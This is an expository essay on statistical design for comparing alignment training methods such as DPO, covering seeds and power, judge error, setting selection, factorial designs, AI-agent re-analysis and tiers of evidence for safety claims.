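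Two methods can also differ even when a comparison finds no difference. With five seeds each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead extends about 2.5 points either side, so two methods with the same average score in those runs could still differ by 2 points. To show that they are practically equal, a team has to choose a difference too small to matter and run enough seeds to rule out anything larger. If the methods really are equal, this takes about 13 seeds each for a limit of 2 points and about 50 for a limit of 1 point, again with 80 per cent power.

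Small models make this affordable. Li's whole study cost about $705, at $3 per GPU-hour, and each run in the comparison of variants took about 0.3 GPU-hours. Training all 20 methods with 24 seeds each would cost about $430. At 7 billion parameters, where a DPO run took 6 GPU-hours, the same design would cost about $8,600.

More seeds don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of test questions. For a score of 50 per cent on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, this standard error is 1.4 points, though part of it cancels when both methods answer the same questions. The error matters if the claim is about school mathematics in general rather than those 1,319 questions.

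### When the judge makes mistakes

An unreliable judge makes a real lead look smaller. If the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, as in the study by Spangher and colleagues, and errs equally often in both directions, a method that truly wins a share $w$ of comparisons will appear to win

$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w.$$

A true win rate of 60 per cent therefore appears as 54 per cent. With 200 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 61 per cent, so the method might seem no better than its rival.

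Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts after calculating that this would give 80 per cent power. With a perfect judge, detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent would take about that many prompts (194). With their judge, it would take about 1,220, and 200 prompts give only about 20 per cent power. In general, using a judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies the required number of prompts by about $1/(2a-1)^2$, which is 6.25 for 70 per cent accuracy and 1.6 for 90 per cent.

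More prompts can't correct a judge that favours one method. Suppose a judge recognises 80 per cent of the new method's true wins but only 60 per cent of DPO's. If the two methods are equally good, the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, but the new method appears to win 60 per cent of comparisons. A larger test would make that misleading figure more precise. The team should have people judge a sample of the same answers and measure the two error rates separately.

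### Randomly chosen settings

A claim such as "method A usually beats method B" is about a population of settings. To test it, a team can list the base models, datasets, libraries and judges the claim should cover, then draw combinations at random.

Suppose the ranking reverses in a share $r$ of the listed settings. The probability that $n$ random settings include no reversal is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

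$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Random settings, all with the same winner | Upper bound on the share that reverse |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if one method wins in ten settings out of ten, the ranking could still reverse in a quarter of all settings. A claim can also hold up after a single reversal. If the same method wins in all 30 of 30 random settings, the upper bound on the share of settings where the ranking reverses is 9.5 per cent. If it wins in 29, the bound rises to about 15 per cent.

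Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial records no cases of a side effect. They often use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at $3/n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, for example, 30 settings without a reversal give an upper bound of 14 per cent.

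*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that recording no adverse events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Comparisons of alignment methods need the same check. If each experiment would detect a true reversal only half the time, the upper bound on the reversal rate from 30 settings doubles to 19 per cent.

The draws must also be independent. Suppose a team tests 30 settings but uses three randomly chosen base models, with ten settings for each. If reversals depend entirely on the base model, the team has made only three independent draws, and the upper bound is 63 per cent. The bound also covers only the settings on the list. Nobody can draw a random sample of next year's models, so extending the claim to them requires a separate argument that they resemble this year's in the relevant ways.

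### Settings chosen on purpose

Most researchers choose their settings deliberately, often because a model is popular or fits on their hardware. The formula for random draws doesn't apply to these choices, since ten convenient settings may all lack the feature that causes reversals. Deliberate choice has an advantage when a team already suspects that a particular feature causes reversals. If that feature occurs in 5 per cent of settings, ten random draws will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, while a team that looks for it can include it every time.

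Political scientists have worked out what deliberately varied experiments can show about the direction of an effect in a new setting. Their central assumption is that the effect there lies within the range of effects in the experiments. Suppose a new loss leads DPO by 1 point on a 1-billion-parameter model, 4 points at 8 billion and 3 points at 70 billion. Under this assumption, its lead at 30 billion is between 1 and 4 points, so the new loss is better there too. The assumption is harder to defend at 400 billion, because the lead might keep shrinking until DPO is ahead.

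If this assumption holds, a significant lead in every tested setting is evidence of a lead in the target. Requiring a lead in every setting is strict, so researchers can instead use a *partial conjunction test* to estimate how many of the tested settings have a real lead. They sort the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, multiply the $r$-th by $K-r+1$, and replace any result that is lower than the one before it with that earlier value. They then use the $r$-th adjusted value to test whether the lead is real in at least $r$ settings.

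Suppose five settings give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The adjusted values are 0.005, 0.016, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. This is significant evidence that the new loss leads in at least four settings, but not that it leads in all five. The result is a useful summary of the experiments, but it no longer guarantees that the new loss leads in the target, where the true lead might resemble the one in the fifth setting.

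Settings chosen at random can lead to better predictions than settings chosen by statistical optimisation. *AExGym* (2024) reports a simulation in which an experimenter observed a treatment's effect at a few sites and then predicted its direction at the others. Choosing sites uniformly at random led to more correct predictions than choosing them with a D-optimal design, a standard method of choosing observations to estimate a statistical model precisely. This is only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that optimised selection is better.

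### Metastudies

Random variation can also reveal why a result fails. Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, proposed experiments that randomise many features that shouldn't matter under the theory being tested. They tried this on a published finding about subliminal perception. In the original experiment, people clicked on the centre of a target after a letter cued them to favour speed or accuracy. The letter reportedly influenced them even when it appeared too briefly for them to notice.

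Six laboratories repeated the experiment with 346 people. Before each block of trials, the program drew new colours, symbols, contrasts and timings, producing up to 4,844 small experiments. The results of about three quarters of these fitted the hypothesis that the hidden letter had no effect better than the hypothesis that it had one. Baribault and colleagues then grouped the small experiments by how often people could identify the letter. The letter had an effect only where people identified it at least 68 per cent of the time, so the evidence was against the idea that letters affect people who can't see them.

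The average effect was 3.4 millimetres, but its standard deviation between experiments was 6.5 millimetres, almost twice as large. Baribault and colleagues suggest treating an effect as robust if the ratio of the standard deviation to the average is below about a third or a quarter. If one alignment method's lead over another is normally distributed across settings, the ranking reverses in about 0.1 per cent of settings when the ratio is one third, 16 per cent when it is 1, and 31 per cent when it is 2.

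They also argue that adding variations helps more than collecting more data for each one. Suppose a team can run 60 pairs, the true lead has a standard deviation of 3 points between settings, and the standard deviation between seeds is 1.7 points. The precision of the average lead then depends heavily on how the team divides the pairs among settings and seeds.

| Settings | Seeds per setting | Standard error of the average lead |
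|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 3 | 0.7 points |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 points |

The last design gives the most precise average, but with one seed per setting it can't separate differences between settings from chance. Repeating some settings would solve this. A bigger problem is that each new setting may need fresh tuning. With 20 trials for each of two methods, 60 settings would take 2,400 tuning runs, while three would take 120. Baribault and colleagues accept that their approach is impractical when data are expensive, and that researchers can rarely list every feature that might matter.

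### Causes and factorial designs

Testing a method in many randomly drawn settings can't establish why it wins. Suppose the developers of a new loss test it in 59 random settings and tune it more than DPO in every one. If it wins them all, they can conclude that their whole procedure, including the unequal tuning, would produce a win in at least 95 per cent of settings. But they still don't know whether the loss is responsible. A single comparison with equal tuning would be more informative, as would any test that distinguishes the loss from another plausible explanation for the wins.

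Testing whether a reported lead is real may take few runs if the lead is large. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.7 points, three seeds per method are enough to distinguish a 6-point lead from none with 80 per cent power. The claim doesn't need a certain number of wins, but with too few runs the test may be too noisy to tell a real lead from none.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead if the effect of one factor depends on another. The table gives invented values for a new loss's lead over DPO, in points, for two model sizes and two kinds of training.

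| | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −5 | −5 |
| 7 billion parameters | −4 | +3 |

A team that starts with full training of the small model and changes one factor at a time will find that LoRA makes no difference to the lead and that the larger model improves it by 1 point. Adding the two effects predicts a lead of −4 when both factors change, but the true lead is +3. The 7-point difference is an *interaction*, an effect that one factor has only in combination with another. A *factorial design* can detect the interaction because it tests all four combinations.

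Li's experiment on LoRA and model size didn't include one of the four combinations, full training at 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether SimPO's rise came from size alone or from size and LoRA together.

A factorial design also uses runs efficiently. With 24 measurements of the lead, a team can make six for each of the four combinations. It can then estimate the average effect of LoRA by comparing 12 measurements with the other 12, and use the same 24 to estimate the effect of size. If it changed one factor at a time, it would have three combinations with eight measurements each, and could only compare eight with eight for each effect. In the factorial design, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many measurements.

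Testing every combination of seven factors, one for each rival explanation listed earlier, would require 128 settings if each factor had two options. A *fractional factorial design* can estimate all seven average effects from eight chosen settings, but it can't distinguish some of them from interactions between other factors. It suits a first search for the factors that matter. The team can then test every combination of the two or three factors with the largest effects.

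### What cheap re-analysis can add

Some changes in setting require no new training. If a team has saved its models' answers, it can score them again with another judge, a different rule for extracting numbers, or a correction for length. AI agents now make this kind of work easy.

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 20 published papers that used a large US cancer registry. They divided the papers' findings into 2,190 claims. An agent read each paper, wrote new analysis code and reproduced 77.4 per cent of the claims. A number counted as reproduced if it came within 5 per cent of the published value. Of the 420 claims the agent clearly failed to reproduce, about 60 per cent failed because of problems with the data, such as records that were no longer available, and about 11 per cent failed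 because of the agent's own errors.

The agents then looked for choices, such as which patients to include, that might have affected the 579 findings they had fully reproduced. They proposed defensible alternatives, ran them and flagged 55 findings, or 9.5 per cent, that might change in a major way. Experts reviewed ten of the 55. In nine, they found that the agents had not shown a consequential change under a defensible alternative, and the tenth needed further review.

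The agents are therefore useful for finding results worth checking, but their warnings are weak evidence that a result is fragile. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and reviewing flagged findings can't show how many fragile ones the agents missed. One of the main procedures changed only one choice at a time, so it would have missed interactions like the one between model size and LoRA.

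In alignment research, using agents saves the most when the doubt is about scoring. An agent could check in an afternoon whether one method still beats another under a second judge, but checking the result on a different base model still requires paying for training.

### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Ordinary AI research reports average performance to show that a system can do something, but an average can hide the failures that safety research must rule out, including those caused by an attacker or an unfamiliar situation.

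The two standards can favour different methods. Suppose models trained with method A comply with 1 per cent of ordinary harmful requests and 40 per cent of those from skilled attackers, while the rates for method B are 2 and 10 per cent. A does better on a random sample of ordinary requests, but B does better in a deliberate search for weaknesses. A company that expects attacks should usually prefer B.

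Counting successful tests is also a slow way to rule out rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary uses, a team needs 2,995 random tests without a failure. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and showing this the same way would take about 3 billion hours without one. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers lack the records of past failures and the stable systems that would make such a number meaningful. He accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and aims instead for a research record that outsiders can check and challenge.

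In a pilot study of how often alignment papers meet this standard, he examined ten: four on RLHF, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on the inner workings of models and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of alignment papers that do extends to 27.8 per cent. Only four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none of those four was about RLHF. Nine discussed their limitations substantively.

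Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. That is probably right, but his pilot study is weak evidence for it. He coded all ten papers himself, and a larger study with a second coder is still under way. A new paper also can't cite replications that others carry out later. Researchers would need to follow alignment papers for several years after publication to find out how often anyone checks their results.

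His proposal doesn't demand the same evidence for everything. It has four tiers, and the examples in the table apply them to alignment methods.

| Tier | Example | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A suggestion that capping DPO's gap might help | Clear labelling as conjecture and a list of uncertainties |
| Research claim | "The new loss beats DPO on these benchmarks" | An analysis plan, all results including failures, and materials for replication |
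| Safety claim | "The new loss makes models less deceptive" | Independent replication or adversarial testing, a red-team report and an audit of uncertainties |
| Deployment-critical claim | "This training makes the model safe to release" | All of Navaie's requirements, unless publishing details would itself be dangerous |

Most comparisons between preference losses belong in the second tier. For many decisions that depend on them, a large experiment may not be worth its cost. Suppose a team is choosing a loss for a 7-billion-parameter writing assistant and thinks the new one is 60 per cent likely to be better. If it chooses wrongly, it will lose $2,000 before it notices and retrains the model. Choosing the new loss therefore has an expected cost of 0.4 × $2,000, or $800, which is the most that even a perfect comparison could save on average. At Li's prices, training both methods with 24 seeds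 would cost about $860, so the team would do better to pick the new loss and watch the results.

If the wrong choice would cost $2 million, a perfect comparison would be worth up to $800,000. The calculation also changes if the team wouldn't notice its mistake in time to reverse the choice. Users soon complain about a bad writing style, but they may not complain about a model that deceives them.

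Strict standards of evidence can also delay an improvement. Suppose a company will release a model either way, and must choose between an old training method with known faults and a new one that appears to have fewer. Rejecting the new method for lack of worst-case evidence doesn't avoid the risk, because the old method lacks that evidence too. Moderate evidence may be enough to justify switching methods, but far more is needed to claim that the resulting model is safe to release.
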